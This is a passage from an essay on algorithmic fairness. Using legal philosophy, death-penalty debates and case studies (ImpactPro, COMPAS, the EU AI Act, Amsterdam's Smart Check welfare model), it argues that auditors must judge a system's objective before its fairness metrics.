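Raz changed his mind in 2019, arguing that the virtue of the rule of law is that it tends to ensure that governments act with the manifest intention of serving the people they govern. A government doesn't violate the rule of law by honestly misjudging those people's interests. This view makes purpose part of the assessment again, at least for a welfare office or a court. It is less useful for criticizing a predatory lender, because Raz starts from the premise that governments may act only in the interests of the governed, and few people think a private firm has to meet that standard.

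A different worry is that legality makes some wrongs possible. Leslie Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, accepts that the rule of law is a human good but denies that it is an unqualified one. In a society that runs on custom, rules exist only if most people accept them. Officials who make and enforce law can keep the system going with much less support. This allows more efficient oppression, makes the rules more remote from the people who live under them, and may placate some of those who should resist. Green calls the vice that accompanies legality "legalism", which partly consists of valuing legality too highly relative to the other things a political system should provide.

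Leslie Green also points out that people can think high fuel consumption is a defect in a car without thinking that a society with cars is better than one without them. They need only believe that, if there are going to be cars, efficient ones are better. In the same way, someone can want a detention model to have equal error rates if a court uses it, and still want the court not to use it.

### What kind of procedure a scoring algorithm is

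Sometimes, however, a fair procedure makes its outcome just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice by whether the right outcome can be defined independently of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is sure to produce it.

| Kind | Separate standard for the outcome? | Does the procedure always meet it? | Rawls's example |
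|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Dividing a cake |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | There is nothing to meet | A series of fair bets |

A fair division of a cake gives everyone an equal share, and people can secure this by having whoever cuts the cake take the last piece. A court should convict a defendant only if he or she is guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this, so a completely fair trial can still convict an innocent person. With bets, there is no separate fact about who ought to end up with the money, so if the gamblers actually play and the game is fair, whatever distribution results is fair too.

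This last kind is the only one in which a fair procedure makes the outcome fair, and only when the background conditions are also fair. The players must have joined freely, and nobody may cheat. An honest deck doesn't make a player's losses just if that player was forced to the table at gunpoint.

A model that looks for fraud or forecasts crime is an imperfect procedure. Some claimants have committed fraud and others haven't, and the model misclassifies some of them. Equal error rates spread the mistakes evenly across groups, but they don't turn the model into a fair game, whose results are just because the game produced them. Perfect accuracy wouldn't be enough either. A model that correctly identified every future violent offender would be a perfect procedure for finding those people, but its data couldn't show whether the state may jail them for crimes they haven't committed, because that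 depends on what they are owed.

When people can't agree on a separate standard for judging outcomes, they may be tempted to treat a procedure as pure. *How to Criticize the Death Penalty* (Dolinko, 1986) describes something like this in American law. The Supreme Court had taken the view that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular murderer should live or die, so an accurate death sentence was simply one produced by a process without constitutional defects. In Rawls's terms, that comes close to treating an execution like the result of a fair bet.

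But a pure procedure can fairly allocate only what it is permissible to hand out. If two patients are equally ill and a hospital has one bed, a coin toss is fair, because both have the same claim and one of them must go without. A draw can't justify a burden that nobody ought to bear. If the Logan-Nolan company chose its victims by a lottery with equal odds for everyone, the people selected would have just as much reason to object to being turned into slurry.

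Some uses of algorithms might qualify as pure procedures, such as a random draw for places at an oversubscribed school, but a draw doesn't need a scoring model. An organization usually scores people because it thinks some are better choices than others, and that judgment depends on a standard, separate from the procedure, that someone has to defend.

### Two kinds of injustice

While Rawls's distinction concerns procedures, the one in Joel Feinberg's 1974 article "Noncomparative Justice" concerns the complaints of the people subject to them. Justice, on the traditional definition, means giving people their due. In what Feinberg called noncomparative justice, what a person is due depends only on facts about that person. An innocent person, for example, is owed an acquittal however the court treats anyone else. In comparative justice, what a person is due depends on what others get, as when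 parents divide an inheritance among their children.

Suppose a welfare office is deciding whether to accuse two claimants, A and B.

| What happens | Who is denied what they are owed regardless of others? | Who is treated worse than someone in the same position? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest, and the office accuses A | A | A |
| Both are honest, and the office accuses both | A and B | Nobody |
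| Both are honest, and the office accuses neither | Nobody | Nobody |
| Both are guilty, and the office accuses A | Nobody | A |

Moving from the first row to the second removes A's comparative complaint, leaves A's noncomparative complaint unchanged, and gives B a new complaint. Moving from the first row to the third removes both of A's complaints without making B worse off.

A fairness metric measures comparative injustice between groups. The rates that go into it also show how often people in each group are wronged, since every false accusation wrongs the person accused, but subtracting one rate from the other discards this information. If the purpose is wrong, even the rates leave out some of the people wronged. Someone who thinks it unjust to jail people on a forecast would say the court also wrongs the defendants whose forecasts were correct, and the false-positive rate doesn't include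 them.

The last row of the table is the most controversial. A is guilty and gets what the rules prescribe, so A may seem to have nothing to complain about. In the 1980s, two writers debated this point as it applies to the death penalty.

### Whether it matters who else escapes

American states that use the death penalty execute only a small minority of their murderers. Critics said that the selection was arbitrary or racially biased. Ernest van den Haag, a prominent defender of the death penalty, answered that this does no injustice to the people executed. He argued that if a murderer deserves to die, the execution is just, and the only injustice is the undeserved leniency towards the others. Stephen Nathanson replied in 1985 that arbitrary selection does make executions unjust. He also pointed out that van den Haag assumes that the people executed are the ones who deserve it, which a critic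 of arbitrary selection denies. If officials have no rational way to identify the murderers who deserve death, they can't defend their choices by saying that the people they chose deserved it.

This second reply matters for algorithms because the owner of a fraud model can make van den Haag's argument that the people caught are guilty, even if others get away. The argument assumes that the model is right about the people it catches. Dolinko mentions that Texas juries had to base death sentences partly on a forecast of whether the defendant would be violent, and that the American Psychiatric Association estimated that psychiatrists got two in three such forecasts wrong.

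Dolinko agrees with Nathanson that it matters how people are treated compared with others. He imagines three societies. The first imprisons all its murderers, the second executes Black murderers and imprisons white ones, and the third rolls dice to decide which murderers to execute. Van den Haag thought it wrong to treat everybody with equal injustice rather than do justice to some. On that view, if murderers deserve death, the society that executes nobody is the worst of the three. Dolinko finds it hard to take seriously a theory on which a society improves by switching from imprisoning all murderers to executing only the Black ones.

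Someone who opposes the death penalty will prefer the society without executions anyway, so that comparison mixes two issues. A cleaner comparison is between the society that selects by race and the one that rolls dice, supposing that both execute the same number of people, all guilty of equally bad murders. Van den Haag's principle gives no reason to prefer either. Most people would probably say that selecting by race is much worse, and since everything else is the same, the difference must be the discrimination. This seems to be good evidence that comparative injustice is real, even among people who all deserve their punishment. Removing that injustice has limited value, though, because a society that killed people by dice would be free of racial bias and still appalling.

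Dolinko rejects van den Haag's answer, but he doesn't think critics of the death penalty should rely on arguments about its unequal use. He separates procedural objections, which concern how a state selects the people it executes, from substantive objections that execution is wrong however the state selects them. Many opponents had turned to procedure because substantive arguments tend to end in deadlock, but Dolinko argues that this doesn't avoid the deadlock. If the system is as arbitrary as its critics say, it is also too arbitrary to send people to prison for life. Critics reply that death is different, so a degree of arbitrariness that is tolerable for prison is intolerable for execution. But then they need to explain what makes death so special, which takes the kind of substantive argument they had hoped to avoid.

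That is perhaps too strict. A person can believe that graver decisions need more equal treatment without believing that the gravest ones are always wrong. But Dolinko is right that the number doesn't come from the procedure. An auditor who allows a gap of five percentage points for a model that selects advertisements but one point for a model that detains people is making a judgement about detention.

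The same is true of errors. Van den Haag pointed out that government trucks kill innocent bystanders, yet nobody wants to abolish trucks, because their benefits are worth it. Dolinko agrees that the certainty of some wrongful executions doesn't by itself rule out the death penalty, but it does mean that the penalty must have some benefit large enough to outweigh them. So whether an error rate is acceptable, even one that is equal across groups, depends on what the system achieves.

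The death penalty also shows that an audit can compare the wrong people. Studies that Dolinko reviews found that people who killed white victims were more likely to receive a death sentence than people who killed Black victims. Yet one of them found that white homicide suspects in Georgia and Florida were about twice as likely as Black suspects to be sentenced to death. An audit that compared only defendants would have suggested that the system disfavoured white people. On the critics' interpretation, the main victims of the discrimination were Black citizens, whose lives the courts valued less, rather than the defendants. Dolinko warns that the studies sometimes conflicted and came mostly from southern states.

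### Spreading a wrong more evenly

These arguments support the view that unequal treatment under a wrongful rule is a separate wrong from the rule itself. Equal treatment can remove that wrong while the rule continues to harm everyone it reaches. Leslie Green points out that, as a matter of logic, any legal system that produces both something good and something bad has still produced something good. When an institution singles people out because of their race, they suffer both the harm and an insult to their standing, and ending the insult is an improvement for them even if the harm remains.

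The case for equal treatment is clearest when the total harm stays the same. In the welfare example, moving both groups to a false-accusation rate of 6 per cent spared 200 people in group A, and 200 people in group B were falsely accused instead. Those 200 are worse off, but they have no stronger claim to escape a false accusation than the people they replaced. If the office will make the same number of false accusations either way, it seems right that they shouldn't fall mainly on one group.

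There is also a political argument for equal treatment. In a 1949 Supreme Court case about advertising on delivery trucks, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone what they want to impose on a few. Politicians risk little when a rule burdens only an unpopular minority, whereas a rule that burdens their own voters may not last. If that is right, spreading a wrong could help to end it. But a fairness metric compares groups within the population that a system already covers. A welfare office that accuses Black and white claimants at equal rates still accuses no one who is too well off to claim welfare, and those may be the people whose complaints would have had an effect.

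But an institution can also even out a wrong by doing it to more people. Philosophers call a version of this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. It seems odd to call a change an improvement in any respect if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The slurry company's fix is an extreme example, since white men gained nothing from it. Even if the change removed an insult to them, it would be hard to justify to someone the company killed only because of the fix. That person lost something far more important than equal treatment, and didn't cause the inequality.

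Correcting the racial disparity in death sentences could create the same problem outside satire. To show that it values Black and white victims equally, a state could seek the death penalty more often for people who kill Black victims. Dolinko cites FBI figures for 1985 in which 94 per cent of murders with Black victims were committed by someone of the same race. If prosecutors applied the new policy evenly to those cases, most of the additional people on death row would be Black.

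Whether this would be an improvement depends on whether the death penalty is just. Van den Haag could welcome the extra executions as justice the state had failed to do. An opponent of the death penalty would see the people executed as additional victims, and would want the state to close the gap by executing fewer people who kill white people. Either policy could bring the disparity to zero.

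## Judging the objective before the metrics

Debate over racial gaps in death sentences returns to whether a state should execute anyone, but most people who audit algorithms never ask whether the system should pursue its objective at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this bias laundering, and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, auditors measure the system's compliance, and the choice is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

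Ragnedda and Ruiu would add a "power test" to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews. It asks who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gets the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest the decision. These questions are good for finding out who is in charge. They are less good for finding out whether the system should exist, since an accountable agency with a proper appeals process can still pursue a bad end. A fuller procedure has five steps:

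1. State in one sentence what the system decides, what it predicts and what purpose this serves.
2. Find out who chose the objective and the target variable, and what they rejected.
3. Ask whether only the system's errors do harm, or whether its correct decisions do too.
4. Compare the system with the alternatives, including not building it.
5. Find out who can contest the goal, and not only individual decisions.

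An auditor should judge the objective before computing any fairness metric, because that judgment determines what the metric ought to compare. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that a model's accuracy is always relative to an output variable that somebody chose. Error rates depend on the same choice, so an auditor who starts with the metrics accepts the builder's definition of an error.

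### Writing the objective down

The one-sentence statement matters most for predictive optimization. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses this term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A program that applies an agency's existing eligibility rules doesn't count, because officials wrote the rules. In predictive optimization, the choice of which outcome to predict determines most of the policy, as it did for the college that chose to predict grades.

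On their project's website, Wang and colleagues set out the parts of eight such systems. Four of them are:

| System | What the owner wants to know | What the model predicts | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | A new arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or how high to set bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
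| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Whether to offer a patient extra care |

A sentence for COMPAS might read: "The court decides whether to release a defendant by predicting whether police will arrest that person again within two years, in order to prevent crime before the trial." The prediction doesn't match the goal, because defendants usually wait much less than two years for a trial and an arrest isn't the same as a crime. Wang and colleagues also note that arrest data are probably biased against Black people, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

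The sentence has to state the purpose because the same prediction can serve different ends. A lender might forecast repayment to avoid loans that would ruin people, or to find the borrowers who can bear the highest rates. Owners will naturally describe their purposes flatteringly, so it is safer for an auditor to base the sentence on what the model predicts, where the owner sets the cut-off, and what then happens to people.

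### A health algorithm that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the ImpactPro algorithm had a badly chosen target. Health systems used it to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. At the large academic hospital that supplied the data, the programme automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for enrolment, and doctors considered enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

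The algorithm was close to fair at predicting cost, the target its builders had chosen. Among the highest-scoring 5 per cent of patients, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. An accurate forecast of costs was therefore bound to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poor transport, competing demands from work and children, and distrust of doctors.

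It isn't obvious, however, that anyone had made a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable in one respect, because these programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer responded to the study by defending the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and urging hospitals to ensure that underserved patients got effective care. That defence is coherent if the purpose was to find expensive patients. If a hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, it had bought the wrong tool, and a plain statement of the algorithm's target and purpose would have made that clear.

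A demand for fairness alone might not have been enough. The New York Civil Liberties Union reported that state officials asked UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm, to show that it was "not racially discriminatory". The company could have responded with the cost figures.

The study's best-known result is that Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in a simulation that kept the original scores. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races were equally ill at the margin. This measures how large the disparity was, but it doesn't show what a new target would achieve. People often misreport the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for example, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase.

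To find that out, they trained three models in the same way, each on a different target and without information about race. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
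| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target almost doubled the share of Black patients, without any fairness constraint. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together, the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model's target to a combination of health and cost and kept the rest of the model the same. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, and they hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

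The manufacturer and the researchers could instead have kept cost as the target and required the model to select more Black patients. That would have helped some people, but the model would still have ranked patients of each race by cost, so it would have kept missing very ill people of any race who couldn't get to a doctor.

The new target is still a stand-in. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that the patients who would benefit most from extra care aren't necessarily the sickest, and that finding them requires estimating the care's effect on each person. Statistical tools can help developers choose a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one called AEquity, which its developers tried on the same problem with records from 1,024 patients. But such tools can only compare targets that someone has already thought of measuring.

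In this case, a better target clearly leads to a better system, because the decision gives people something good. The harm comes from errors, mainly overlooking people who need care. Not building the model would still be worth considering. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping more people than on finding the neediest more precisely. The system did worst on the last of the five steps. Few patients knew that the algorithm existed. Researchers discovered the problem with its target because they had unusual access to its workings, and the manufacturer decided whether to change the target.

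### COMPAS without the racial gap

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. As Green recounts, they found that among defendants who were not arrested in the two years after scoring, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same probability of reoffending for defendants of both races. Chouldechova's formula explains how both claims could be true, and researchers spent years arguing about which metric mattered more.

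Narayanan's question, whether using COMPAS would have been just without the disparity, is separate from that argument. If the health algorithm identified need perfectly, the sickest patients would get extra care and nobody would have much reason to object to the selection. With a perfect COMPAS, courts would still jail people who had not been convicted of anything. Even the correct decisions would do harm because, as Green notes, pretrial detention makes a defendant more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later.

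Green also objects to even a perfect tool because discrimination has left many Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely. A tool that predicted reoffending accurately would therefore label a larger share of Black defendants high-risk, and detaining them would punish Black communities for circumstances that other people had imposed on them. This objection would not apply if reoffending rates were equal across racial groups. The objection that detaining people based on a forecast fails to treat them as responsible agents would still apply, because it is noncomparative, meaning that it does not depend on how others are treated.

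Green's own method, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts by asking whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If either is true, reformers should first look for ways to reduce the underlying inequality or make the decision less damaging, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. For bail, this might mean using forecasts to offer defendants housing or other support rather than to jail them.

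Considering the algorithm last is useful because people who start with one tend to look for problems it can solve. But Green considers ordinary fairness methods appropriate if neither of Green's opening questions reveals a hierarchy, and those questions can miss a harm that falls on everyone equally. The surveillance system in *POTs* might pass this test because it reduces everyone's privacy by the same amount. An auditor should therefore ask separately what a system's correct decisions do.

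### How much crime a detention has to prevent

Detention could still be worth the harm if it prevents enough crime. Narayanan compares two studies whose findings seem to conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Either change could also reduce racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues left judges and society to decide how much crime must be prevented to justify detaining one person, and argued that better predictions would help whatever they decided.

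Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) studied how much risk a person must pose to justify detention by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays very bad. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people.

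Suppose most people would rather be burgled than spend a month in jail. A court jails ten defendants for a month, each of whom had a 30 per cent chance of committing a burglary in that time. It prevents about three burglaries by imposing ten jail terms, each of which most people consider worse than being burgled.

The studies are compatible, because one takes the relative harm of crime and detention as given and the other estimates it. By Stevenson and Mayson's standard, jailing 41.9 per cent fewer people with no extra crime would be a large improvement, although more than half of the detentions would remain. The option that cuts crime by 24.7 per cent would leave as many people in jail as before. Someone told only that the algorithm beats judges and narrows racial gaps would have no reason to prefer either option.

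Neither study is conclusive. The simulated gains are upper estimates, and real judges don't always follow a score. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, so white defendants benefited more. The survey results depend on how well people can imagine jail, and the analysis gives a defendant's suffering the same weight as a victim's. That seems right for people who haven't been convicted, but some voters would disagree. Someone who thinks the state must never jail people based on a forecast would reject the whole calculation.

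### Comparing the system with not having it

Kleinberg and colleagues compare an algorithm with judges who jail people based on their own predictions. Courts could also jail fewer people without any new forecasts. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Green also cites evidence that detention prevents crime while it lasts but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime.

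Wang and colleagues suggest that prediction makes such options easier to overlook. A model that ranks people by risk is well suited to choosing whom to lock up, but less useful to a court that wants to rehabilitate people or help them turn up for their hearings. It also doesn't show how the decision will affect the person. Some evidence suggests that setting bail higher makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. If so, a court that raises bail for high-risk defendants helps cause the reoffending it predicted.

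To find out how common such problems are, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples of predictive optimization, and studied eight with serious consequences. They looked for seven flaws in each: predictions that don't lead to good decisions, poor target variables, unrepresentative training data, low accuracy, unequal performance between groups, weak rights of appeal, and vulnerability to gaming. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, whereas critics now usually have to prove harm. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the milder claim that these systems fail "on their own terms".

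The evidence is uneven. For one life-insurance tool, all seven findings are partial or circumstantial, which Wang and colleagues attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. Secrecy justifies asking a company for evidence, but it doesn't show that the flaw exists. Wang and colleagues also chose the eight systems partly because their consequences are severe, so these systems may not be typical. Still, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the party that has the data and wants to use the system, particularly when a public body burdens people who can't go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues would ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

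They deliberately leave out objections to the institutions that use these systems, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because the officials in charge can dismiss those as beyond their control. Most of their tests concern whether a system achieves its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that achieved all three would pass those tests even if its purpose were indefensible.

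If a system fails, its owner still needs another way to make decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler categories, such as those used for COVID-19 vaccines, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that a lottery would suit bail. Removing an algorithm can leave a bad institution unchanged, with judges or caseworkers making the same mistakes less visibly, so a fair comparison has to include how those people actually decide.

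### Bans and conditions in the EU AI Act

Legislators can judge purposes too. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and attaches conditions to others. Article 5 forbids, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring, manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, and most software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. These bans have applied since February 2025. A good fairness score does not exempt a system from them, so software that read the emotions of workers of every race equally well would still be illegal unless it served a medical or safety purpose.

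The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits and much of policing, and permits them under conditions. Some organizations that use such systems must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, this involves describing the context, identifying the groups affected, assessing the risks and arranging for redress.

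The EU AI Act bans some crime forecasting and allows some under conditions. Article 5 prohibits using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree with statements about treating people roughly, but it also uses criminal records, so in Europe it would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act therefore restricts the evidence used to make a forecast but doesn't settle whether a state may jail people because of one.

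The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as credit and policing until December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed the duties while officials completed standards and guidance. They see the delay as a chance to improve the assessments.

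Critics worry that listing a use as high-risk makes it respectable. Green counted the Commission's original 2021 proposal among rules that treat bias as a statistical property of an algorithm, and argued that such rules fail to prevent many harms. The final law goes further by adding an impact assessment. Ragnedda and Ruiu call such assessments necessary but incomplete. The Act encourages organizations to involve affected people only "where appropriate", and existing frameworks often don't make clear who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose. By contrast, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST calls for organizations to decide whether to go ahead with a system at all.

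Narayanan is more favourable and credits the Act with a comprehensive approach to accountability, but is unsure whether it will work or produce "compliance theater". A defender could also point to the Act's recitals, where the drafters wrote that classing a system as high-risk doesn't mean its use is lawful under other laws. That answers the charge that the Act itself approves of these uses. But a vendor can still advertise its compliance, and nobody can yet measure how the public will respond to duties that aren't in force.

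### Goals that officials can't state in advance

A practical objection is that officials often don't know their goals until they see the options. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in a 1959 paper on "muddling through" that administrators choose by comparing a few specific policies, rather than by ranking their values first. They often agree on a policy without agreeing on why. Lindblom thought this was unavoidable because people can't say how much freedom they would give up for security in general, only whether they prefer one particular arrangement to another. If he was right, asking a committee to state its objective in one sentence may produce something as empty as "improve public safety".

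Narayanan thinks Lindblom was largely right and sees this as a serious weakness of algorithmic decisions, since a model needs a definite goal before anyone can train it. If officials put off choosing that goal, the most persistent party may get its way, or engineers may pick whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the move to algorithms favoured maximizing benefits over considerations such as who deserves an organ, apparently with little public debate.

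Lindblom's argument is therefore a reason to treat the sentence as provisional, but officials still have to write it. They can draft it, build rough versions of the system with different targets, see whom each would select, and then revise it. The three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained allow this kind of comparison. A hospital board might struggle to say how it weighs cost against illness, but it could look at three lists of patients and say which it would defend. Narayanan likewise suggests combining the discussion of values with building and testing the model. If officials still can't agree on a target, they have reason to doubt that a predictive model suits the decision.

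### Who has the authority to judge a goal

Even if a goal can be stated clearly, engineers and auditors may not be the right people to judge it, because nobody elected them. Narayanan argues that technologists who build models for public bodies lack the authority to choose those models' objectives. An auditor who failed a bail system because they opposed pretrial detention would be overruling a legislature.

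But engineers who stick to the metrics still make policy. Wang and colleagues point out that an agency that buys a system often hands policy decisions to the developer without realizing it, as when American courts adopt a private company's risk score. An engineer who chooses arrests as the target because the data are available has made a decision about criminal justice. Reporting that choice to the people with authority over it respects them more than making it quietly.

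Most of the five steps don't require an auditor to overrule anyone. An auditor can record who chose the target, what they rejected, what happens to people when the model's prediction about them is correct, and what the agency would do without the model. The auditor can ask a legislature or court to judge whether detention is worth its harms, and warn them that the fairness score has no bearing on that question. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also give affected communities a chance to influence the objective before a system goes into use, while Green wants the public to decide whether to use an algorithm at all.

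Public control may not lead to better goals. Voters can support harsh detention policies, and Narayanan observes that redistribution remains unpopular in the United States, which has limited what fairness reforms can achieve there.

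## Welfare-fraud models in Amsterdam and Britain

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials asked welfare recipients for advice, tested the model for bias and corrected some of the bias they found. They dropped the model in 2023 after a live trial. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, later investigated the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave the journalists the model and its documentation. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the records itself and sent them the totals.

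### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had good reason to worry about bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Dutch national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city itself had used an older scorecard that rated welfare applicants partly on their education, neighbourhood and gender, and on whether they had children.

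The accusations in the childcare scandal fell unevenly across ethnic groups, but even if they had fallen evenly, the state would still have ruined thousands of innocent families. Amsterdam tried to learn from both problems. It wanted Smart Check to treat groups equally and to reduce the number of people the city investigated.

### What Smart Check predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to an investigator if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. The investigation may also delay payments. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city hoped Smart Check would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening.

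The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 items, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each item raises or lowers a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that any application scoring above 0.56 was investigated further.

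Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is not the same as fraudulent. It learned this from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation. The data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. The model therefore learned to imitate investigators' conclusions about an unusually suspicious group, and the city then applied it to all applicants.

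The Amsterdam model's stated purpose was kinder than that of most fraud models. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Recipients have to repay benefits they weren't entitled to, so finding a mistake early can spare them a large bill. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. But this reasoning only justifies investigating people whose applications contain mistakes, because everyone else bears the burden of an investigation without benefiting from it.

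### Which groups the first version over-flagged

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four metrics:

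| What the metric measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group it wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flags among people who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model disfavoured non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants did worse on the last row, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

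Amsterdam chose to equalize the metric in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth metric, which it thought measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

Unlike the false-positive rate in the third row, the false positive share can hide a difference in how often innocent people are flagged. The figures in the table imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40 per cent of the non-Dutch. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent, to match the Dutch share, and changed nothing else. The wrong flags would still have been spread over fewer innocent people in the non-Dutch group, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 34 per cent chance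 of an investigation and an innocent Dutch applicant a 26 per cent chance. Under the city's definition, this wouldn't count as a difference.

### Reweighting the data

To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training the model. Suppose there are 100 past cases from each of two groups, and investigators flagged 60 of the non-Western cases and 50 of the Western ones as worth investigating (these numbers are invented). A learning algorithm will pick up on anything in the data that distinguishes the two groups, even without data on nationality. The developer can weaken the link between group and label by counting each flagged non-Western case as 0.92 of a case and each flagged Western case as 1.1, so that both groups contribute about 55. Among the remaining cases, non-Western ones count for more and Western ones for less.

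Amsterdam's adjustment followed this pattern, and on the test data it gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct the difference between men and women, which remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the fourth metric, the share of flags that are wrong, grew substantially. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference increased.

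Chouldechova's formula shows that groups with different base rates usually can't be equal on every metric at once, but a model that was more accurate for everyone could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing the trade-off to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. Still, reweighting doesn't add information about who has made a mistake, so it is not surprising that the improvement made some people worse off.

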